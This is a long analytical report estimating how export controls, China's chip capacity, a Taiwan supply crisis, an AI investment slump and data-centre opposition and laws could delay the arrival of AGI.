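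### China's countermeasures

China refines most of the world's gallium and rare earths. Gallium goes into power electronics, and rare-earth magnets go into the motors of precision machines, including those that make chips. China has restricted exports of both, and of germanium and antimony, but suspended many of the limits under a trade truce. Tom's Hardware's *China threatens 'countermeasures' in the face of new AI GPU rental* reports that the truce lasts until November 2027 for gallium, germanium and antimony, but until 10 January 2027 for rare earths. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that after BIS announced its rule on rented chips, China's commerce ministry threatened unspecified countermeasures if the United States persisted.

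China may gain more leverage from older kinds of chips, which go into almost every electronic device. In *Chained to China* (2025), the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, warned that cheap Chinese chips could drive other producers out of business and leave the United States dependent on China. An AI data centre needs many of these chips for power and cooling, so a shortage could delay construction even if Nvidia's processors arrived on time.

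The Chinese government's limits on buying American chips create a market for Huawei and other domestic chipmakers, but they also leave Chinese AI laboratories with less compute today. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong alone would provide about two thirds as much compute as all the AI chips Huawei is expected to make in 2026.

### How much compute China has

China has received only about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022, including chips it makes itself, compared with 72% for the United States, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Export controls explain only part of this gap, because Chinese AI companies also have less money. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

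Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, shows what Chinese chips can do at scale. It has the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, or 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Yet its computers draw 170 megawatts, 18% of the power at Colossus 2, so it gets less than half as much computing from each megawatt. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028.

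Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's total compute. It combines two estimates. The first starts from indictments and news reports, which allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents went missing or left legal supply chains, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The second multiplies the number of black-market dealers in China by how much each sells. The combined estimate's 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected.

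Trade records also point to smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

Even less is known about rented compute. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is nearly half of the world's supply and would be right only if Chinese customers rented almost everything American laboratories don't, so the true figure is probably much lower. But even the lower figure matches the estimate for smuggling. None of this compute counts towards China's 10% share, because the chips are in other countries. Enforcing the new rental rule could therefore hurt Chinese laboratories more than the end of H200 sales.

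### Whether Huawei can fill the gap

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so their total computing power would be 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million.

Memory is the main limit. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before the December 2024 restrictions, but Epoch AI expects this supply to run out in 2026. Of Huawei's 1.5 million chips this year, half will use slower memory, only about 240,000 will use Chinese HBM, and the rest will use stockpiled or smuggled HBM.

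If Huawei could use only Chinese HBM, it would produce about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, while Nvidia would produce nearly 100 million. CXMT is expanding quickly, so Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM should shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. But Nvidia's chips, which now do 2.7 times as much arithmetic per gigabyte of memory as Huawei's, should do nine times as much by 2028. SMIC can't buy EUV machines, and its best process fits only half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC's.

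Software widens the gap further. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, with help from Huawei's engineers, but couldn't complete the run and went back to Nvidia.

China's position could improve after 2030. A commenter on *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* thinks China might overtake the United States if it masters EUV while power shortages hold back American data centres. Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese EUV machines before 2030. Even its optimistic scenario for that year gives Huawei 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, fewer than Nvidia will ship in 2026.

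### Slowing China and slowing AGI

Export controls slow China. By the rule for one-time gains, a laboratory with a tenth of the leader's compute and equally good algorithms would be about ten months behind. The measured gap is a little smaller, at four to nine months, perhaps because Chinese laboratories train on the outputs of American models. Nvidia's output is 26 times Huawei's this year and could be 100 times Huawei's in 2028. If Chinese laboratories had to rely entirely on Huawei, that increase would put them about six months further behind.

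The first AGI will probably come from whoever has the most compute, and controls give American laboratories slightly more of it. Nvidia can sell nearly every advanced chip it makes, so a chip that doesn't go to China goes to someone else. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the new rule would not affect revenue because the company has a backlog of orders, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). The investment bank Jefferies had forecast that the rule could cost Nvidia $44–62 billion in data-centre sales next year.

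Export controls benefit the leading laboratories only slightly. Suppose controls reduce China's share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 10%. The rest of the world then has 90% instead of 80%, or 12.5% more. If the leading laboratories get the same increase, AGI arrives log(1.125) / log(15) = 0.043 years sooner, or about two weeks.

Lost research could easily cancel this out, because Chinese laboratories publish many of their methods and can run fewer experiments with fewer chips. If the loss reduced the worldwide yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency from 3-fold to 2.9-fold, a four-year wait for AGI would grow by more than two weeks. So controls probably change the date of the first AGI by weeks, and it isn't clear in which direction. They would matter much more if American laboratories slowed down and gave China a chance to overtake them.

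### Does scarcity make laboratories more efficient?

Some critics of export controls argue that they backfire by forcing Chinese laboratories to use limited computing power more efficiently. Their usual example is DeepSeek, which trained its V3 model in 2024 on about 2,000 H800s. Its engineers set aside part of each chip to manage communication because the links between chips were slow. They also used 8-bit arithmetic and a mixture of experts. V3 performed about as well as leading American models that probably cost far more to train. Scarcity could also help Huawei, since developers who have to use its chips find faults in the software and help fix them.

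Compute is still just as valuable to companies that have to save it. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem for his company than money. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, said the new rental rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. American laboratories are short of chips too, so they have much the same reason to save compute. They can also use DeepSeek's published methods on many more chips than DeepSeek has.

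Some of DeepSeek's work, such as its handling of slow links between chips, was a direct response to the controls. But nobody knows how efficient its models would have been with more chips. The company might have found the same efficiency gains sooner, because it could have run more experiments.

The case for strict controls rests on the number of chips involved. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Scarcity alone could not plausibly make Chinese laboratories efficient enough to make up for losing that many chips, especially since they would keep most of their efficient methods if they got the chips.

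### What a Taiwan crisis would stop

Taiwan makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to Geopolitical Monitor's *East Asia Semiconductors Will Decide the Next US-China Arms Race*. TSMC has begun making AI processors in Arizona, but these processors need advanced packaging, and most of the capacity for that is in Taiwan.

China could stop chip production in Taiwan without attacking the factories. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel and stores only a week or two's worth of natural gas, so a blockade could soon leave TSMC short of electricity. An invasion could destroy the factories or scatter the engineers who run them. The research organisation RAND worked through such a scenario with American officials and companies, and *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* concludes that they would generally have no good short-term response.

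Existing chips would keep working. Cloud companies usually expect their servers to last five or six years, and more than 60% of the world's stock of AI chips is less than a year old because the stock grows 2.6-fold a year. For the first few years, a crisis would mainly stop compute from growing. AI laboratories could also take over chips from other users, and doubling their share would recover about three months of progress.

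Replacing the lost factories would take years. TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. Governments could speed up construction in an emergency, but every builder would need machines from the same few suppliers, and many of the most experienced engineers might be stuck in Taiwan.

### How long the delay could be

If Taiwan's factories stopped for four years and factories elsewhere kept supplying a tenth of the usual number of new chips, the world's stock of compute would grow by 16% a year instead of 160%. If the leading laboratories' compute grew at the same rate, the delay would depend mostly on how fast algorithms kept improving.

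| During the four-year stoppage | Progress made, in years at the normal pace | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms still become three times as efficient each year | 1.8 | 2.2 years |
| Algorithms improve at half that rate (1.7-fold a year) | 1.0 | 3.0 years |
| Progress slows in proportion to compute growth, as Whitfill and colleagues assume | 0.4 | 3.6 years |

The first two rows compare growth in effective compute with the normal fifteenfold a year, and the third compares compute growth with the normal fivefold. The true delay could be shorter if chipmakers caught up quickly once production resumed, or if compute growth had already slowed before the crisis. If compute would have grown by only 50% a year without the crisis, the delay in the first row would fall from 2.2 years to about eight months. By the same calculation, a six-month blockade that left the factories intact would cause a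 delay of three to five months, plus the time needed to restart production.

The loss of Taiwan would delay AGI less if AGI were already close. Under the assumptions in the first row, a laboratory that needed one more year of normal progress would take about 2.2 years, a delay of 14 months. If it already had enough compute for AGI, the loss would hardly matter.

Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war between the United States and China over Taiwan would also cost the world about $10.6 trillion in the first year, or 9.6% of global GDP, according to Insurance Journal (2026). With losses on that scale, AI companies would struggle to raise money even for the chips they could still buy. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in chip supply, which gives Chinese leaders a reason to avoid a war.

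Estimates of the chance of war are judgements, because there is no record of similar cases from which to calculate one. In 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson, who then commanded American forces in the Indo-Pacific, told the Senate that China might threaten to take Taiwan within six years. Bloomberg Economics judged in February 2026 that war didn't appear imminent.

Even a small risk of a long stoppage pushes back the average forecast for AGI. If the risk were 3% a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance over five years would be about 14%. If a stoppage delayed AGI by three years, the average date would move back by about five months. The median date would move much less, because in most cases the stoppage wouldn't happen.

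## Can investors keep paying for the growth?

Private companies and their investors pay for nearly all of the world's AI compute. By late 2026 the largest of these companies were investing about as much as their businesses brought in, so further growth increasingly depends on lenders and new shareholders. Spending can probably keep rising for a few years, but if the laboratories' compute kept growing at its recent pace, it would become unaffordable around 2030 unless AI greatly enlarged the economy.

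### How the cycle works

Investors fund AI because they expect it to earn more later. Technology companies spend the money on chips and data centres, developers use these to train and run better models, and customers pay to use the models. When revenue rises, investors provide more money. Large data centres take a year or more to build, so companies have to spend before they know how much revenue will follow.

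The cycle can stop even if models keep improving. Customers may find that a better model saves them little money, or competition may push prices so low that customers get most of the benefit. According to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), the company's revenue would have grown by about $600 million more between the second and third quarters of 2026 without price cuts and discounts. Construction can also run late. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) notes that Microsoft lowered its spending forecast for the year by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were slow to deliver capacity.

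Investors may also demand a higher return. At the end of November the American government was paying almost 5% a year on ten-year bonds, according to Newsit's *Wall Street* (2026). A risky data centre has to offer investors considerably more than that.

### What the largest companies spend

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, by Fitzgerald's count. Understanding AI's figure of 118% includes Oracle, but that alone probably doesn't explain the gap. Most of the money went into chips and data centres. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays the Financial Times, and Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) give figures for each company. Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations generate minus its capital expenditure.

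| Company | Capital expenditure, third quarter | Free cash flow, third quarter | Planned capital expenditure, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $75.8 billion | −$33.5 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $51.4 billion | −$9.1 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | $18.6 billion | $170 billion |
| Meta | $35 billion | −$2.1 billion | $135–145 billion |

Over the first nine months of the year, the four companies invested $496.7 billion and took in $498 billion in cash from their operations, according to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım* (2026). A year earlier, their operating cash exceeded their investment by $144 billion. Since then, investment has grown by 93% and operating cash by only 24%, so they can't sustain this growth in investment from their own income.

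They have started to raise money from investors. Alphabet, Google's parent, plans to sell $85 billion of new shares and Meta $95 billion. The four companies and Oracle also issued $218 billion of bonds in nine months, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). The article cites a Bank of America estimate that the largest cloud companies could invest up to $1.16 trillion in 2027, about $163 billion more than their operations would bring in.

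### What the laboratories earn

Anthropic published its accounts in October in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American companies must file publicly before they sell shares to the public. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) reports that revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. Third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at that rate. An auditor has to check the annual accounts in such a filing, but usually doesn't have to check the quarterly ones.

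Before the filing, outsiders had to rely on the company's "run rate", which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. In May, Anthropic (2026) put it above $47 billion. The filing later showed second-quarter revenue of $11.6 billion, equivalent to $46 billion a year, so the claim was about right.

OpenAI's figures are much less certain because they come from a single unnamed source quoted by Reuters. The source said OpenAI told investors in October that its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion and would rise to $70 billion by the end of the year. OpenAI declined to comment, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

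Anthropic roughly breaks even on its operations. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and a loss of $567 million in the third, mainly because it rented extra compute at short notice and high prices. Its reported net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half was mostly an accounting effect. Lenders could convert their loans to Anthropic into shares, so the value of that debt rose with the value of the company.

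Anthropic's spending commitments are more worrying. They total $895.4 billion, mostly for compute, which is 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. AdValorem's *Anthropic's Amended S-1* (2026), an adviser's blog that cites CNBC and Reuters, says $69.8 billion of this falls due within a year. It adds that Anthropic could cancel or avoid some of the rest, because $213.8 billion is subject to termination rights or conditions. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, investments and available credit at the end of September, which is enough to pay the first year's bills, but it will need much more revenue to pay the later ones.

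### The fall in technology shares

American technology shares reached a record on 6 October 2026 and then fell for most of the next two months. The four largest spenders lost about $900 billion in market value after publishing their results at the end of October. On 5 November the Nasdaq-100, an index dominated by technology companies, fell by 6.4%. The broader S&P 500 lost 4.4%, according to *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that investors feared the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data-centre construction, and that smaller builders were already struggling to raise money.

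Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion by selling its first public shares at $83 each. Less than a week later, the price briefly fell below $74, and the Nasdaq-100 was at one point 20% below its October record, according to CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026).

Share prices recovered much of their loss within days. The Business Times' *Wall Street ends higher as bruised AI trade steadies* (2026) reports that Anthropic's shares cost almost $111 by 1 December. The S&P 500 was 5.3% below its record, though Nvidia was still down about 34%, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia, other AI stocks rise and help Wall Street recover* (2026).

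When its share price falls, a company keeps the money from shares it has already sold, but selling more becomes less attractive. If Meta's shares fall by a third, for example, it has to sell 50% more of them to raise the same $95 billion. So the fall could slow spending in 2027 and 2028 without affecting the data centres already under construction.

### How fast spending would have to grow

If chips become 30% more cost-effective each year, spending must grow by a factor of 4 / 1.3 = 3.1 a year for compute to quadruple annually, which is consistent with Epoch AI's looser "more than double". If chips improve by 49% a year, as they did from 2023 to 2025, the factor would be 2.7.

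The table starts from Epoch AI's rough figure of $1 trillion of AI investment in 2027 and assumes that world output is $120 trillion that year and grows by 5% a year, including inflation. The percentages are shares of world output.

| Year | Spending grows 3.1-fold (compute 4-fold) | Spending doubles (compute 2.6-fold) | Spending grows by 70% (compute 2.2-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $1 trillion (0.8%) | $1 trillion (0.8%) | $1 trillion (0.8%) |
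| 2028 | $3.1 trillion (2.4%) | $2 trillion (1.6%) | $1.7 trillion (1.3%) |
| 2029 | $9.5 trillion (7%) | $4 trillion (3%) | $2.9 trillion (2.2%) |
| 2030 | $29 trillion (21%) | $8 trillion (6%) | $4.9 trillion (3.5%) |
| 2031 | $90 trillion (61%) | $16 trillion (11%) | $8.4 trillion (6%) |

Britain spent roughly 7% of its national income on building railways in 1847, at the height of the "railway mania", and investment collapsed soon afterwards. On the fastest path, AI spending would reach that share of world income in 2029. A year later it would make up most of the world's investment, since total investment is about a quarter of world output.

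The starting figure hardly matters. If investment in 2027 were $1.5 trillion, the fastest path would reach each share only about four months sooner.

World spending doesn't have to follow this path while the laboratories can take over chips from other users, perhaps until about 2029. After that, investors would pay for fourfold growth only if they expected AI to do a large part of the world's work. Wages make up about half of world output, so AI that could replace much of that labour might earn enough to justify even $29 trillion, but investors would have to spend the money first.

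### Is the boom a bubble?

Debt is one reason to think investors may not keep paying for the growth. The most exposed companies are the "neoclouds", such as CoreWeave, which borrow to buy AI chips and rent them out. CNA reports that in late November investors demanded a yield of almost 18% on CoreWeave's bonds, and that the cost of insuring the debts of Oracle, Alphabet, SpaceX and CoreWeave against default reached a record. Some borrowing takes the form of leases, such as the $40 billion deal for chips and servers that SpaceX agreed with the investment firm Apollo, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026).

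Chips also lose value quickly, unlike railways. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on chips that last five years, and its investors want a return of 10% a year. The chips must then bring in $264 million a year on top of their running costs. If investors want 18%, that rises to $320 million. If the chips last only three years because newer ones make them obsolete, they must bring in $402 million a year even at a 10% return. A shorter chip lifetime can therefore matter more than a large rise in interest rates.

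In a circular deal, a supplier invests in a customer that then buys the supplier's products. When Anthropic went public, AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought $26 billion of its shares privately, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). All seven profit when AI laboratories buy more compute. Such deals can make demand look stronger than it is, and if the laboratory fails, the supplier loses both a customer and its investment. But other investors supplied about three quarters of the $107 billion Anthropic raised.

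Customers' profits from AI are also disappointing so far. The consultancy McKinsey reported in *The state of AI in 2026* that more large companies were using AI agents widely, but the share of companies that saw any effect on profits had stayed at 37%.

Revenue is the best evidence against a bubble. Anthropic's revenue grew by 47% in the third quarter, down from 144% in the second, but at 47% a quarter it would still more than quadruple in a year. The company had more than 11,900 customers who each spent at least $100,000 in a year, up from about 950 a year earlier. It has also used little of its investors' money. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion.

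Demand also seems to exceed what the industry can supply. Google says it can't satisfy all the demand for its data centres, and its cloud revenue doubled in a year. Anthropic paid high prices for short-term compute, and Second Thoughts took the company's frequent outages earlier in 2026 as a sign of strain. Cloud revenue is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because part of the growth at Google and Amazon comes from Anthropic, which is a customer of both.

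Share prices are also inconclusive. On 1 December the S&P 500 traded at about 17 times its companies' expected yearly earnings, compared with roughly 25 times at the peak of the internet bubble in 2000. But the expected earnings include chipmakers' profits from the AI boom, and those profits would shrink if the boom ended.

Investors could lose a lot of money even if AI turns out to be as useful as they hope. Many people who bought railway shares in the 1840s or internet shares in 1999 were right about the technology and still lost most of their savings.

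### Earlier collapses in AI funding

Funding for AI research has collapsed twice, in periods researchers call "AI winters". Governments paid for most of the work before the first one. In 1966 an American committee reported that computer translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and most of its funding ended. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's Science Research Council that AI methods worked on toy problems but failed on realistic ones, where the number of possibilities grew too large to handle. Britain stopped supporting AI at most of its universities. Meanwhile, Congress had pressed the American military to pay only for research with a clear military use.

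Funding for AI returned around 1980 because of expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. Researchers had developed them when funding was scarce. Stanford's MYCIN, for example, could recommend treatments for blood infections by the mid-1970s.

The second collapse began in 1987. Companies had been buying expensive computers built to run Lisp, then the main programming language of AI, until ordinary workstations became just as fast and much cheaper. Expert systems also proved costly to update and failed on cases their rules didn't cover. The defence agency DARPA cut its AI spending around the same time, and funding stayed weak until at least the mid-1990s. Work on neural networks continued. In 1989 LeCun and his colleagues at Bell Labs trained one to read handwritten digits, and banks later used the technology to read cheques. Two other researchers published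 the LSTM, a type of neural network, in 1997.

Both AI winters came after AI had failed to do what its supporters promised. A crash today could instead start with models that work well but cost more than they earn. It might also do more damage to hardware development. Computers kept improving through both winters because people bought them for other purposes, but spending on AI now funds most of the development of leading chips.

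### What a crash would do to compute

A crash would cut orders for new chips, but the existing ones would keep running. Running and cooling an H100 chip takes about 14 cents of electricity an hour at a typical industrial price, while customers pay a few dollars an hour to rent one. If an owner went bankrupt, its creditors would therefore want to keep the chips running or sell them to someone who would.

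The world's stock of AI chips grew 2.6-fold in the latest year, so new chips added 1.6 times the stock at the start of the year. If companies spent the same amount the next year on chips that were 30% more cost-effective, they would add 1.6 × 1.3 = 2.1 times that starting stock. The total would grow by 80%, from 2.6 to 4.7 times the starting stock. In the table below, the slump lasts three years and the laboratories keep the same share of the world's chips.

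| Spending during the slump | Growth of the world's stock over three years | Delay if algorithms still become three times as efficient each year | Delay if progress slows in proportion to compute growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at its old level | 4.2-fold | 1.3 years | 2.1 years |
| Halves | 2.6-fold | 1.4 years | 2.4 years |
| Falls by 90% | 1.3-fold | 1.7 years | 2.8 years |

The delay from each slump is measured against three normal years, in which the laboratories' compute grows fivefold a year. Holding spending constant is enough to cause most of the delay, because fivefold growth requires spending to rise every year. As with a Taiwan crisis, the delays would be shorter if compute growth had already slowed.

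Laboratories with cash could also buy chips cheaply from companies that failed. They might still do less research, because a laboratory that can't raise money has to use more of its chips to serve paying customers. Google and Microsoft could keep paying for research with profits from their other businesses, so a crash would probably leave fewer laboratories developing the most advanced AI.

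## Can public opposition and law delay AGI?

Public opposition has already delayed some American data centres. AI laws mostly govern how companies test, document and use their models, and few limit training. On current forecasts, the data-centre delays would push AGI back by days or weeks, while a national halt to construction could push it back by most of a year.

### What the public thinks

Worrying about AI, wanting rules for it and accepting slower progress are different opinions. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center asked 5,023 American adults about the growing use of AI in daily life. Half were more concerned than excited, and 10% were more excited than concerned. Pew's international survey that year found as much concern in Italy but less in South Korea, where 16% were more concerned than excited. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products had more benefits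 than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans and 36% of the Dutch. Ipsos polls China online, so its respondents there are more urban and better educated than the country's population as a whole.

In a Gallup survey from spring 2025, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. Respondents didn't have to give anything up to agree, so fewer people might accept a particular slowdown that raised prices or let China catch up.

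An Economist/YouGov poll published on 25 August 2026 found that 61% of Americans opposed a data centre in their own community, according to Globes' *אמריקה רוצה AI אבל אף אחד לא רוצה חוות שרתים בחצר האחורית*. Fewer, 47%, thought new data centres were bad for the country, so some people apparently object mainly to the location. Another August poll, by Heatmap Pro and Embold Research, found 75% against a data centre near their home, while Americans had been roughly split a year earlier, according to Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026).

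It is less clear how much this affects votes. In an NBC exit poll in November, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*. But Wisconsin voters in an earlier Marquette poll ranked data centres below the cost of living, immigration and the economy.

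### From local anger to cancelled projects

Electricity bills are the most common complaint. In the Economist/YouGov poll, 62% expected a local data centre to raise theirs. Fortune (2026) cites studies projecting that data centres will raise wholesale electricity costs by 6% to 29% by the end of the decade, though wholesale power is only part of a household's bill. People also object to noise, water use, tax breaks and secrecy. *Why Texas Is Making Data Centers Wait* (McEntush, 2026) describes how a developer in Hood County, Texas, asked officials to support a tax waiver for "Project Patriot" without telling them which company was behind it.

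More than 300 American cities, towns and counties have banned or paused data-centre construction, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026). In July, New York became the first state to do so, pausing state permits for up to a year for sites that draw 50 megawatts or more. But of the 14 other states that had considered a ban or delay by July, six rejected it and another's governor vetoed it, S&P Global reports.

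Estimates of the damage vary widely. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counts 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first quarter. The same group counted 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026). Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) counts only cancellations but reaches $260 billion for the first nine months, half of it in the third quarter. McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) gives $64 billion for the third quarter, about half of Heatmap's figure. Heatmap thinks its total is too low, because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment.

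A cancelled project may not mean any lost computing power, because developers often propose several sites and build on one, so construction is a better measure than cancellations. Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed for the First Time* (2026) used satellite images to find that developers started building 8.4 gigawatts of capacity from July to September, 28% less than in the previous quarter but 55% more than a year earlier. In October they started another 4.6 gigawatts, the second-highest monthly total on record.

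Local bans also don't delay many of the data center projects in their area. The research firm SemiAnalysis checked the projects one by one and expected delays to only 2.3 of the 21 gigawatts in places with a ban or pause, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. Often the ban doesn't cover the site, the developer already has a permit, or the pause will end before the developer needs one. These figures leave out the Texas permit pause.

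Developers can also challenge rejections in court. Saline, Michigan, rejected a $16 billion data centre, but the developer sued, the township settled, and construction went ahead. UA.News' *Over a quarter of Pennsylvania data center projects halted or delayed* reports that a Republican congressman from Pennsylvania has proposed a law to protect towns from such lawsuits.

### The Texas pause

Texas has more planned data-centre capacity than any other state. Requests from large new customers to connect to its main grid rose from 63 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 474 in June 2026, more than five times the grid's record demand. Data centres made up about 90% of the total. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, ordered an audit of every data centre waiting for a connection (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*).

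The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reports that the grid operator, ERCOT, suspended its first joint study of large power users, known as Batch Zero. ERCOT also stopped approving data centres and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more to switch on, so a finished building might have to wait for power. Smaller sites were exempt from the pause on approvals, and developers could continue building.

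They could also avoid the grid by generating their own power, and about half of the state's planned capacity will do so at least in part. But a gas plant needs an air permit, and on 21 September Abbott told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits to data centres. Some construction permits went through anyway until the regulator shut down its automated filing system, according to HPPR's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026).

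On 3 November Abbott unexpectedly lost his re-election to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised a stricter pause. By 16 November the regulator was issuing permits again, although ERCOT's full findings weren't due until 10 December. The grid pause was apparently still in force at the end of November. Hinojosa wants a new moratorium from 19 January until the legislature passes protections for residents. Those protections will need the approval of the state senate, which Republicans still control.

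Forecasts of the delay differ partly because much of the queue was never likely to be built. In September ERCOT conditionally placed 204 projects, totalling 66 gigawatts, in its top category and excluded 373 projects, totalling 302 gigawatts, from Batch Zero. *AI data centre boom is set for upheaval*, by Doan, Ford and Eckhouse, reports that Gordon Johnson of GLJ Research considers about 13 gigawatts immediately exposed. He expects projects that have power but lack environmental permits to slip by 12 to 18 months. Rystad Energy counts only the projects it expects developers to build. In *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America’s Data Center Pipeline* (2026), it estimates that about 3 gigawatts will be delayed if Hinojosa's pause lasts until September 2027, and more than 10 if pauses continue for another year.

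### What the delays are worth in months

With the longer pauses, Rystad Energy expects the United States to have 170 gigawatts of data centres at the end of 2029 instead of 177, a difference of 4%. If the leading laboratories lost 4% of their compute, AGI would arrive about five days later by the rule for one-time gains. If effective compute were by then growing only 4.5-fold a year, the delay would be ten days.

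The November elections put more capacity at risk outside Texas. Nine states now have a governor or governor-elect who has imposed or promised a data center pause, and these states hold 41% of planned US capacity, according to Cleanview's *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers*. Most of these pledges cover only new construction. Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen (2026) calculate in *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* that about three quarters of the capacity due in 2027 in the 20 largest state markets is already under construction.

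They consider 2028 much less secure. Before the election they estimated that about 30 gigawatts planned for that year would be in states with a pro-pause governor if every such candidate won. Several lost, so the figure is high. If all 30 gigawatts slipped into 2029, capacity at the end of 2028 would be about a fifth below the roughly 150 gigawatts that Rystad Energy's forecast implies. Losing a fifth of their compute would set the laboratories back by one to two months. The loss could be larger because new sites get the newest chips, or smaller because the laboratories can outbid other users for the remaining capacity.

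Some laboratories are more exposed to a pause than others. According to Cleanview, all of OpenAI's planned sites are in states whose new governors backed one. TecnoAndroid's *Data center USA, moratorie meno temute* reports that OpenAI is considering expanding its computing power more slowly. But if only OpenAI slowed down, a competitor could still reach AGI on the original schedule.

Lasting opposition would matter more than a pause. If it cut the growth of training compute from fivefold to fourfold a year, the remaining wait for AGI would be 9% longer, or more than four months on a four-year wait. Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a federal moratorium on data centres. If such a law halved the growth of the laboratories' compute for two years, AGI would come seven months later if algorithms kept improving at their usual pace, and a year later if their progress slowed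 in proportion to compute. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but President Trump, who has called data centres a goose that lays golden eggs, could veto the bill.

### What AI laws touch

Laws about AI itself have so far put less pressure on the date than rules about buildings and power.

| Law | What it governs | Could it change the date of the first AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Documentation and copyright; for the largest models, also risk testing, security and incident reports | Barely, though it could delay a release in Europe |
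| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Published safety plans, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | Barely |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Published safety plans, incident reports | Barely |
| State pauses on data centres | Where and when companies can build | By days or weeks |
| Proposed federal moratorium | Data-centre construction nationwide | By months or more |

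The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10^26. Training Grok 4 took an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above both thresholds, but crossing them only adds duties for the developer, who may still train a model of any size. Illinois's SB 315 also concerns oversight of developers rather than the size of their training runs.

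These laws can still cost developers money. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, or about $2 billion for a company with annual revenue of $68 billion. It can also restrict a model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. But a company could develop AGI and use it internally before selling it in Europe. A delayed release would slow development mainly by reducing the revenue available for the next model.

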